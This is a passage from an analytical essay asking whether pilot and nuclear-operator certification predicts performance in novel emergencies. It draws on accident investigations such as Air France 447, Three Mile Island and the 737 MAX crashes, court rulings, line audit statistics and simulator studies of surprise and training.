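The BEA's question has a clearer answer for Three Mile Island, where replacing the crew would probably have changed only how soon somebody noticed the mistake. Derivan counts about a dozen operators at the two plants who shut off the pumps or accepted the decision, all convinced that it was right. They were doing what operators had learned to do, whereas other flight crews had avoided or quickly corrected the action that proved fatal on Flight 447.

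### Warnings that stopped on the way

Babcock & Wilcox had the chance to warn its other customers. On 1 November 1977 an employee named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the pumps without regard to the pressure. Kelly suggested guidelines for operators but, writing to more senior people, asked for their "thoughts" rather than a decision. Derivan argues that the memo also left out the most important fact, that the level had risen because the water was boiling.

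A colleague named Walters replied nine days later, after talking to the company's training department. Walters thought the operators had responded correctly given their training, and assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse. The manager of the training department, who could have changed the lessons, had also received Kelly's memo.

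The NRC's reviewers also missed the event's main lesson. Their entry lists the missing relay as the cause, so a plant without that defect could learn little from it. Derivan recalls that the NRC's regional office did object to the plant's own report for not describing shutting off the pumps as an error. The report's main author, who had been in the control room, did not believe that shutting them off was an error.

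On 29 March 1978, a day short of a year before the accident, an electrical fault made the relief valve at Three Mile Island fail open. According to the NRC, the operators did not realise this because nothing on the panel showed the valve's position. The valve closed when power returned, four minutes after the event began. The plant's owner then fitted the indicator light that misled the crew during the accident.

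After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC sent plants a bulletin explaining that the operators had apparently stopped the pumps too early because of the level gauge. The explanation was a couple of sentences long, and the NRC could have written the same about Davis-Besse in 1977.

### Air France's nine reports

Both accidents had precursors, which are earlier, less serious events with the same cause. Companies and authorities had reports of both failures but did not act on them properly. This is an objection to using either accident as evidence against certification, because the fault may lie in how they handled precursors rather than in a limit on what tests can show. Hopkins argued much the same about Three Mile Island when he called it an ordinary failure of management.

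The record of Flight 447 gives this objection considerable support. According to the BEA, Air France's A330 and A340 pilots filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed during cruise between May 2008 and March 2009. Seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning. Two captains remarked that the failure could unsettle a crew, partly because there was so much to analyse.

The airline's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots and checked recordings for any loss of control. In autumn 2008 they concluded there was no immediate danger. That November the airline sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note about six of the events. The note mentioned crews had not felt the aircraft approach a stall even though the stall warning had sounded, but did not repeat the procedure. Pilots could easily have taken it to mean that a stall warning in these conditions was false.

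Air France's engineers were pressing Airbus for a technical solution, and in April 2009 the airline decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, six days before the accident, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

Airbus knew of sixteen such incidents at ten airlines between February 2005 and March 2009. It classed the failure as "major", the second lowest of four grades, on the assumption that crews would be trained in the procedure. Under that grade, Airbus did not have to report the cases to EASA. EASA instead learned of the problem in September 2008, when the French authority passed on a letter from Air Caraïbes. EASA reviewed the incidents with Airbus and decided in March 2009 not to make new probes compulsory.

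All of these organisations relied on crews to handle the failure until better probes arrived, but none established whether crews were using the procedure. Because every aircraft had come through safely, the arrangement seemed to work. The BEA concluded that the review of incidents had produced a technical remedy for the icing but had not identified the crews' response as a risk.

### The criminal case

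French courts have disagreed about whether this history amounted to a crime. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but Air France and Airbus later stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted them in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), that court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident.

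On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus and convicted both of manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Both companies had denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court ruled the crash a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by addressing known risks sooner. Those risks included inadequate pilot training and icing of the probes. Prosecutors had also cited poor training, as well as a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter*.

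In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), issued on the day of the verdict, Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed to the earlier dismissal and acquittal. Air France said it would appeal too, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The Court of Cassation reviews points of law and does not retry the facts, and the conviction is not final until the court rules.

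The conviction strengthens the objection about precursors, but the judges were deciding whether negligence had caused 228 deaths, not what a type rating guarantees. To decide whether better training would have prevented the crash, a court has to consider a question much like the BEA's about a substitute crew. The defence can cite the thirteen flights to show that other Air France crews survived the same failure. The prosecution can answer that none of those crews used the procedure, and that the companies could have found this out from the recordings.

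### What the examinations had missed

The objection is partly right, because neither accident shows that some emergencies are impossible to foresee. Both kinds of emergency were new to the crews, but the manufacturers already knew about them from earlier incidents. Examiners could have used those incidents to test pilots on unreliable airspeed at high altitude and to ask operators about a leak from the top of the pressurizer.

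But people knew about these weaknesses only from real events, through pilots' reports, flight recordings and an incident during a night shift at a nuclear plant in Ohio. The crews concerned had meanwhile gone on passing their examinations. So although the authorities could have discovered the problem, as the objection holds, certification had not revealed it.

In 2006 an internal Air France commission reviewed the airline's accidents and incidents since 1985. It found that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills, and that a loss of common sense and general aeronautical knowledge was "highly noticeable". Yet by the time of the Flight 447 accident, the French authority had not notified the airline of any deficiency as a result of its in-flight checks. The BEA thought this was partly because crews know what an inspector expects and can generally provide it, even when the visit is unannounced.

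More checks of the same kind would probably not have helped. At Babcock & Wilcox, if Derivan is right about the certification examination, more checks would have made things worse, because operators had to show the mistaken response to pass. The authorities needed to compare what crews did in real emergencies with what their training was supposed to teach them. Aviation had no established way of doing this. Regulators approved aircraft assuming that pilots would be suitably trained, but the BEA found that regulators had no defined method for verifying whether a training programme was suitable.

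## Other novel emergencies: crews that failed, crews that coped, and how often each happens

The American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX depended on an assumption about how quickly and correctly pilots would respond to one particular fault. This was a more precise assumption about pilots than the A330's approval had depended on. Two crews faced that fault less than five months apart, and both crashed.

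### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manuals.

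On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other as the aircraft left Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew countered the pushes until the last few, which they only partly reversed, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a larger sensor error started the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

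According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assessed this danger before the aircraft entered service. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and immediately counter it with the ordinary controls. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would carry out the memory items for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions, and Boeing therefore graded the hazard "major", as Airbus had graded the loss of airspeed readings.

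Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. In the real failure, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing left these warnings out of the test because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause. The airline crews therefore faced several warnings that pointed to different checklists, rather than the one clear problem the test pilots had to solve. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these combined warnings would affect pilots' responses.

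The recorder from the Lion Air wreck also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which another crew had met the same fault and landed safely. After several pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, turned it on again, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew completed three checklists and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. An off-duty pilot in a spare cockpit seat helped them.

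The fault was less novel by the time of the Ethiopian crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual, with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to cut off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew did cut it off, but the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down, and the first officer reported that moving it by hand was not working. From the recorder data, the crew appear to have turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

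None of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. But the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. In 2023 the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance, so how much the pilots contributed to the Ethiopian crash remains in dispute.

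A runaway stabiliser was a familiar emergency with an established procedure. Here, though, it came in bursts, alongside warnings about speed and stalling, and was caused by software that the first two crews had never heard of. A changed presentation like this is the mildest degree of novelty, but a licensed crew still failed to cope with it. The simulator trials had not predicted this because they presented one failure without its complications, much as the Lynchburg drills had before Three Mile Island.

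### Air Algérie Flight 5017

On 24 July 2014 an MD-83 flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers for Air Algérie crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board. The Spanish airline Swiftair supplied the aircraft and crew. Malian investigators, working with the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked pressure sensors at the front of the engines. The engines then appeared to be producing more thrust than they were, so the automatic throttle set them too low. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude until the wing stalled, and the pilots did not lower the nose.

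The accident resembles Air France 447, except that the airspeed displays apparently went on working, so the pilots could have seen the speed falling. This makes their conduct harder to explain. They may have had little chance of working out that ice had blocked an engine sensor, but they didn't need to know that to recover from a stall. Two other aircraft of the same family, one of them Swiftair's, had lost speed in the same way in 2002 and June 2014, and their crews had avoided an accident.

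On 28 September 2026 a Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it the maximum of €225,000. The court found that the airline's negligence in training the crew had contributed "de façon certaine" (with certainty) to the accident, according to *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report carried by allAfrica. The defence had objected that the case took no account of a Spanish decision to dismiss the same charges.

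The verdict makes the accident weaker evidence about licensed pilots in general, because another airline might have prepared the same two people better. But it doesn't remove the problem for certification, because if the training was as poor as the court found, the checks these pilots had passed did not expose it.

### Three crews without a fitting procedure

Other crews have coped far better with emergencies at least as strange. United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, was crossing Iowa on 19 July 1989 when a disc in its tail engine burst. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots unable to move any of the surfaces they used to steer, climb or descend. The manufacturer had written no procedure for this because it considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

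The crew found that they could roughly steer the aircraft by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other, and could partly control its height by changing the thrust of both. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help and took over the throttles. This left the three regular crew members free to plan the landing, talk to controllers and look for anything that still worked. The aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City about 44 minutes after the failure. It hit the ground fast, broke up and burned, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

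The NTSB later asked other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, to try the landing in a simulator programmed with the same damage. It concluded that reaching a chosen runway at a safe speed was largely a matter of chance, and that airlines could not usefully train crews to do it. An equally able crew might therefore have crashed with no survivors. Two other crews have lost all their hydraulics in flight. A Japan Airlines crew kept a Boeing 747 in the air for about half an hour in 1985 before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people, and a DHL crew landed a cargo aircraft at Baghdad in 2003 after a missile strike. Because the damage was different each time, the three outcomes don't show which crew was most skilled.

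In a 1991 talk about the accident, Captain Al Haynes, who commanded Flight 232, listed luck first among the reasons people survived. It was daylight and the weather was good. The local hospitals were changing shifts, which doubled their staff, and a National Guard unit was on duty at the airport. Haynes also gave much of the credit to United's teamwork training, which had taught captains to ask for other people's ideas. The four people in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them, but they had never practised this emergency together.

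The pilots of Qantas Flight 32 had too many procedures. On 4 November 2010 an engine on their Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after leaving Singapore, and pieces of it cut through the wing and its wiring. The fault display showed dozens of messages, many with a checklist attached, and the crew took about 50 minutes to work through them. Some instructions no longer made sense for the damaged aircraft. The crew declined to move fuel between tanks, for example, because the pipes might have been leaking. Before landing they tested how the aircraft handled at low speed. They stopped near the end of a four-kilometre runway, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

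An A380 on that route normally had three pilots in the cockpit. This one had five, because a check captain was examining the commander's work and another was supervising the examiner. The crew also had time, since the aircraft could still fly and nothing forced them to land until they were ready.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese just after leaving New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust at less than 3,000 feet. Airbus had designed its checklist for the loss of both engines for failures at cruising altitude, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, got through only part of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had about three and a half minutes to choose a landing place and glide there. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

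Sullenberger drew mostly on general flying skill and quick judgment. One of his first actions was to start a small auxiliary engine that supplies electricity, well before the checklist would have reached that step. With that power, the flight computers kept their protection against stalling, which helped at the end when Sullenberger raised the nose to soften the impact. The pilots of Air France 447 had lost the same protection. In later simulator runs for the NTSB, pilots who turned back the moment the engines failed reached a runway about half the time. In a run with a 35-second delay to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the pilot did not reach one. Luck helped in this case too, since it was daylight, the river below was wide, and ferries were close enough to pick people up within minutes.

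These recoveries depended partly on skills that pilots have to show in a check, such as flying by hand and holding a safe speed. Fitch's presence, the extra captains on the A380 and the ferries on the Hudson also helped, but had nothing to do with licensing. No one can say how much each factor contributed, though simulator trials suggest that chance played a large part in United 232.

In the FAA-sponsored study *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) analysed fourteen accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome, including United 232 and Qantas 32. They found that pilots recognised when a procedure did not suit the situation and solved new problems by trial and error. They also linked the good outcomes to communication, calmness, persistence and a background in military flying. These may well be real advantages,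 but the study included no crews that failed, and those crews may have had them just as often.

### Selection on the outcome

The cases so far are flawed as evidence because each was chosen for how it ended, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. An accident gets an official investigation, a long report and sometimes a trial, and a spectacular rescue may get a film. When a crew handles a strange failure and lands on time, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log.

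Accident reports can be accurate in every detail and still not show how often crews fail. Suppose, to use invented figures, that licensed crews met 1,000 novel emergencies and landed 990 of the aircraft safely. Investigators would write ten reports, each describing a licensed crew that failed. They would write the same ten reports if there had been only ten such emergencies and all ten crews had crashed.

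*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a story from the Second World War. Allied engineers wanted to add armour to bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Wald could examine only the aircraft that returned, whereas accident investigators know the losses in detail and very little about the flights that got home.

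The successful Lion Air crew shows how easily a recovery can go unnoticed. After landing, the captain told an engineer about three warnings, and the aircraft left again with another crew. Investigators could reconstruct the successful flight in detail because its data were still on the recorder when the aircraft crashed on its next flight. If the fault had cleared itself overnight, few people outside the airline would have heard of the recovery.

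Famous recoveries create the opposite bias. United 232 and US Airways 1549 became well known because they ended much better than anyone expected. Someone who collected only such cases could conclude that licensed pilots will cope with almost anything. Combining them with the disasters doesn't remove the bias, because the crews who handled a new problem without attracting attention are still missing.

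### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Finding those crews means watching flights before anyone knows how they will end. Airlines do this with line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a sample of normal flights. The observer records the crew's errors and the "threats" they face, meaning anything that complicates the flight and might reduce its safety margin.

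The largest collection of such data here comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), produced by a working group of American officials, pilots, manufacturers and researchers studying cockpit automation. The group used audits of 9,155 flights around the world. Observers noted bad weather as a threat on almost 60 per cent of the flights and an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent. The group also reviewed accidents and what it called major incidents, which were serious enough for a formal investigation but did not count as accidents.

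| Set of flights | Number | Share with a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flights with an observer | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents | 20 | over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

Malfunctions were thus no more common in the accidents than on ordinary flights, which suggests that crews usually deal with them. The high share among the major incidents fits this, since the working group regarded those as cases in which pilots had contained the problem. The group also warned against simple comparisons between the three sets. That warning is justified, because the group had selected accidents and incidents that bore on automation, and 15 per cent of 26 is only four accidents. Observers on ordinary flights may also have counted faults too minor for an accident investigator to mention.

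NASA researchers Holbrook and Null (2023) used the 20 per cent figure to estimate how often pilots make flying safer. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, they objected to the familiar statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents, which people had cited as a reason to remove pilots from future aircraft. They combined that statistic with the audits and ten years of worldwide accident data. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. If pilots handled a malfunction on a fifth of them, that makes about 126,000 such flights per accident. Dividing by 0.8, because only 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, gives 157,000 for each accident involving a mistake by pilots or others. The same calculation appears in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by ALPA, the main North American pilots' union.

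ALPA overstates what the audits found when it presents the result as the number of times pilots "intervened to keep flights safe". The audits recorded malfunctions that crews had to manage, and many of those flights would probably have ended safely even if the crew had done very little. ALPA also has an interest in showing that airliners need pilots. But even if only one malfunction in a hundred was dangerous, pilots would still have handled more than 1,000 dangerous ones for every accident involving human error.

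The 20 per cent figure does not separate familiar malfunctions from novel ones. According to the working group, crews manage most malfunctions with checklists written for the purpose. It described cases with no checklist, or with several failures and several checklists at once, as "rare", but gave no figure. Its examples were Qantas 32, the DHL flight at Baghdad and two Boeing 777s. One 777 pitched up without warning near Perth in 2005, after its computers accepted data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The other lost thrust in both engines just before landing at London Heathrow in 2008. The group counted US Airways 1549 separately, as another kind of unexpected risk.

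Observers saw malfunctions on about 1,830 of the 9,155 flights. If none of these was novel, the true share of malfunctions that are novel could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 3 in 1,830, or one in 600. At that rate there would be roughly 200 novel malfunctions for every accident, and crews would be coping with at least 99 per cent of them, even if every accident began with one. But if only one malfunction in 100,000 were novel, there would be hardly more than one for every accident, and crews could be failing to cope with most of them. A sample of 9,155 flights is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

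Airlines and manufacturers also told the working group in interviews that failures without a procedure might be becoming more common, because testing every combination of failures gets harder as designers connect more of an aircraft's systems. This was their opinion, and no one had measured whether such failures were increasing.

Audits are much more informative about small departures from the plan, which happen constantly. Only about one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had entered it in the flight computer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than ten million arrivals at American airports, in which 12.4 per cent stayed within the published route and heights. The study did not establish why the others deviated. Pilots may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, but either way they were adjusting to circumstances.

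Crews do not always make such adjustments neatly. The EU check requires a go-around with one engine failed. With all engines running, a lightly loaded airliner climbs so fast that the crew has little time to retract the flaps and level off. The auditors found that crews went around from only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, and that 98 per cent of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The lapses were small and the flights ended safely, but they suggest that practising a manoeuvre in one form may not be enough to fly it precisely in another.

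### Tested skills in untested emergencies

The recoveries make it hard to believe the strong form's claim that passing the tests is no evidence at all of how people act in new situations, because the crews needed skills that the tests measure. Sullenberger had to hold a gliding speed without engines, and the Qantas crew had to land a damaged aircraft within a narrow range of speeds. A pilot who could not keep an airliner within a few knots of the target speed in a check would have been less likely to manage either. This is a judgment about how the recoveries worked, since the record again includes no candidates who failed the tests to compare with these crews.

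An accident in Taiwan comes closer to such a comparison. Sarter and colleagues include the loss of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 among similar emergencies that ended differently. In February 2015 one of its two engines lost power after take-off from Taipei, the captain shut down the other one by mistake, and 43 people died. Taiwanese investigators found that the captain had failed a simulator check the previous year, partly because he knew too little about engine failure on take-off, and had then passed on a second attempt. The failed check was a fair warning, but engine failure on take-off is the most heavily rehearsed emergency in aviation. The case therefore shows that a test can predict conduct in the situation it covers, and is not evidence for or against the strong form. Captains with similar results may also have flown for decades without trouble, and nobody would have investigated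 them.

Many trainers told the working group that the hand-flying exercises in checks are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure skill in anything else. The group found handling errors, including wrong responses to a stall, in over 60 per cent of the accidents it reviewed. It also thought that pilots who knew too little about their aircraft's systems were at a particular disadvantage when no checklist applied. An examination made up of standard items reveals least about how pilots would perform in those situations.

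The 737 MAX crashes and Air Algérie 5017 add support for the weak form but not the strong one. The recoveries are evidence against the strong form, though they don't disprove it. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar failure to pilots with different examination results and record every outcome, including uneventful ones.

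## Simulator experiments: the same emergency, expected and unexpected

Accident investigators cannot choose the emergencies they study. In a simulator, researchers can give the same emergency to one pilot after another, with or without a warning. They record uneventful recoveries as well as failures, so their results are not selected by outcome.

Most of these experiments have used failures that the pilots already knew, but at an unexpected moment or in an unusual form. They measure how well pilots apply a skill when a familiar failure is presented differently, which is the mildest kind of novelty. The results are less relevant to emergencies that nobody had anticipated.

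Researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is the brief reflex to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. An instrument that drifts slowly from the true value can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a pilot may jump at a bang they expected.

### Practised emergencies in an unpractised form

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator. The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground. The pilots faced them both in the form they knew from training and in forms they had not met before.

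All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions. With the unfamiliar ones they often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* notes that they also took longer to respond to the unfamiliar versions. Geven thought that pilots in ordinary drills never practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take, because they know what is coming.

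All 18 pilots passed the familiar versions, and a test that everyone passes cannot rank the people who take it. Some of them probably coped better than others with the unfamiliar versions, but their responses to the familiar ones could not have shown which pilots would do so. This supports the weak form of the argument but not the strong form, because no pilot failed the familiar versions.

Casner and colleagues did not report whether the pilots had been surprised. The unfamiliar versions may have caused trouble because they were unexpected or because they were harder. Schroeder and colleagues (2014) gave pilots surprise stalls at high and low altitude, and the pilots had considerable difficulty applying the recovery procedure they had learned. However, the researchers did not give them an expected stall for comparison.

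### One stall, with and without warning

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tried to fill both gaps. The researchers worked at the Dutch research institute TNO and Delft University of Technology. They recruited 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, briefed them on the FAA's stall recovery procedure, and had them practise recovering from eight upsets, four of which were stalls.

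Each pilot then flew one more stall scenario twice. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot's knowledge. In one run, the researchers announced the stall beforehand. In the other, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and an experiment on sensory illusions had begun. Just as the stall started, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles, so they were looking away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise run first and half had it second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

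The researchers scored each recovery on four points taken from the FAA's procedure.

| Criterion | Pilots meeting it when warned | Pilots meeting it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to the stall warning and avoided a repeat | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

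The pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to first respond to the unannounced stall and 2.0 seconds to the announced one, though part of the delay came from having to look back at the instruments. The deception had worked, since they rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unannounced stall and 1.4 in the announced one.

Sixteen pilots met the criterion for lowering the nose when warned, and 6 met it when surprised. The criterion required them to lower the nose before making any strong movement to level the wings, so one pilot who pushed the nose down as far as the controls allowed failed because he rolled hard at the same moment. All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost about 1,700 feet on average when surprised and 1,500 feet when warned. Surprise made their recoveries slower and less orderly, but it did not produce anything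 like the sustained pull on the stick that kept Flight 447 in its stall.

Many of the pilots also missed criteria when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues attributed this to the short practice session and accepted that fully proficient pilots might resist surprise better. The experiment therefore shows that surprise can disrupt a skill learned the same day, but not how much it would disrupt one that a pilot has practised for years.

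Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more, which counts against the strong form of the argument. Each pilot's score in the announced stall was an upper limit on their score in the unannounced one, so a poor score with warning reliably indicated a poor score without it. The evidence is modest because it concerns a single kind of failure, the score was based on procedure, and every pilot succeeded in the most important task.

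### Predictable and varied practice

Researchers at the same two institutes then studied transfer of training, the degree to which a skill learned in one situation can be used in another. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propeller engines, a type largely unfamiliar to them. All the pilots practised the same failures for about half an hour. One engine failed on six take-offs and on four low passes over a runway, and the rudder failed on another four passes.

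The ten pilots in the predictable group knew in advance which failure was coming and how to deal with it, then practised it repeatedly under the same conditions. The ten in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, and the side, timing and wind changed from run to run. After their first attempt at each kind of failure, they learned what it had been and how they could respond.

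The practice illustrated how speed affects control after one of two engines fails. The thrust of the other engine turns the aircraft to one side and rolls it. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that control roll), but only while air flows over them fast enough, which in this aircraft meant flying above about 80 knots. Below that speed, extra power from the good engine makes the roll worse, although pilots normally add power when flying too slowly.

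In the main test, one engine lost more than half its thrust during a take-off from another airport, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land in a crosswind, which they had not practised with this combination of faults. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway. In the predictable group, two of the ten landed on the runway, four landed elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group made the problem worse by adding power when the aircraft stopped responding in roll.

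Although each group had only ten pilots, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The groups were similar in age and flying hours, and two further tests make it less likely that one group simply had better pilots.

One was a crosswind landing with the rudder locked in the middle, which the researchers announced beforehand. The pilots flew it once before the practice and once after. Like an item in a recurrent check, it involved a known fault and required an accurate landing. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much they had to correct with the controls. This comes close to directly demonstrating the argument's third premise, that people can behave alike in tested conditions and differently elsewhere. However, the measure was narrow, and a sample of this size could have hidden a small difference in skill.

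In the other, a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders, the airspeed reading fell steadily below the true speed after take-off. Among pilots who identified the fault, those in the varied group took 118 seconds on average and those in the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how thrust, speed and control affect one another, without making them noticeably better at dealing with surprises in general. Such training may therefore help when trainers can identify the right principle in advance, but it is less likely to help a crew facing an event that depends on a different one.

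Every group in the experiment practiced, so the results can't show whether predictable practice was better than none. The test also came soon after the practice, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next check.

Training can also vary in how much of a failure pilots see develop. Landman (2023) compared two ways of practising stall recovery. One group brought the aircraft into the stall themselves, while the other started from a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it began to move. In a later surprise stall, the pilots who had watched the stall develop in training lowered the nose less aggressively, but they felt under more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers concluded that seeing a stall develop is worthwhile, even though pilots must delay the correct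 response to see it. An examiner who marked every delay as an error would discourage that kind of practice.

### Calming down before diagnosing

Another approach is to teach pilots what to do in the first moments of any surprise, whatever its cause. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure with four steps and the mnemonic COOL:

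- **Calm down**: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe**: call out the basic readings and what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
- **Outline**: say what the problem seems to be.
- **Lead**: make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned and practised the procedure, while twelve others practised the same failures without it. Both groups then flew four test flights in a simulated light aircraft. On one flight, a flap extended on only one wing. On another, cargo broke loose at take-off and slid towards the tail, which forced the nose up. On a third, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. On the last, the airspeed reading gradually fell below the true speed.

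The researchers judged each pilot against criteria for three aspects of performance. The pilots who had learned COOL met 60 per cent of the criteria for good decisions, such as leaving extra height or a longer final approach, against 34 per cent in the other group. But the COOL group did worse at controlling the aircraft in the first moments, meeting 55 per cent of the criteria against 78 per cent. Both groups met 50 per cent of the criteria for identifying the fault.

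The pilots may have flown worse because they started the procedure before they had the aircraft under control, although the researchers had told them to get control first. The recordings of eight pilots could be used to check this. When the cargo shifted, five of the eight began calling out readings while the nose was still too high. One took the calming breath and recited the readings while the stall warning was sounding. Landman and colleagues suggested that the pilots may have been unnaturally keen to use what they had just learned, and that the procedure might need a first step reminding them to fly the aircraft.

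The pilots who used COOL made better decisions but did not identify the faults more often. A pilot who does not know why the nose keeps rising can still keep extra altitude and test the flaps carefully. The crew of United 232 worked in much the same way when they learned to steer with the engines. Pilots may never find the cause of a novel emergency, so making better decisions without knowing it could be more useful than a better diagnosis. COOL can also go wrong, because even a few seconds of calm observation may be too long during a stall near the ground.

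*Startle Effect Management* (2018), from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), reports the results of a larger trial of a similar method, commissioned by EASA. The 44 volunteers were pilots at the Dutch airline KLM. They learned to sit back, breathe, relax their muscles and check on their colleague, and then to say what they saw and heard before interpreting it. The training consisted of a 90-minute classroom session and a simulator session.

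Instructors had tested some of the pilots before the training. In that test, eight of the 19 with valid results called out their observations before interpreting them. This rose to 13 after the classroom session and 16 after the simulator, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. None of the other changes in the instructors' ratings was significant, including a fall from 17 to 15 in the number of pilots judged to have kept their self-control.

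These results are weaker evidence than the COOL experiment because NLR had no untrained group for comparison. The emergencies also changed from test to test, beginning with blank screens on an approach and ending with a lightning strike, so some of the improvement could have come from an easier scenario or from familiarity with the exercise. The instructors looked for behaviour that the course had just taught, so the results don't show that the crews flew more safely.

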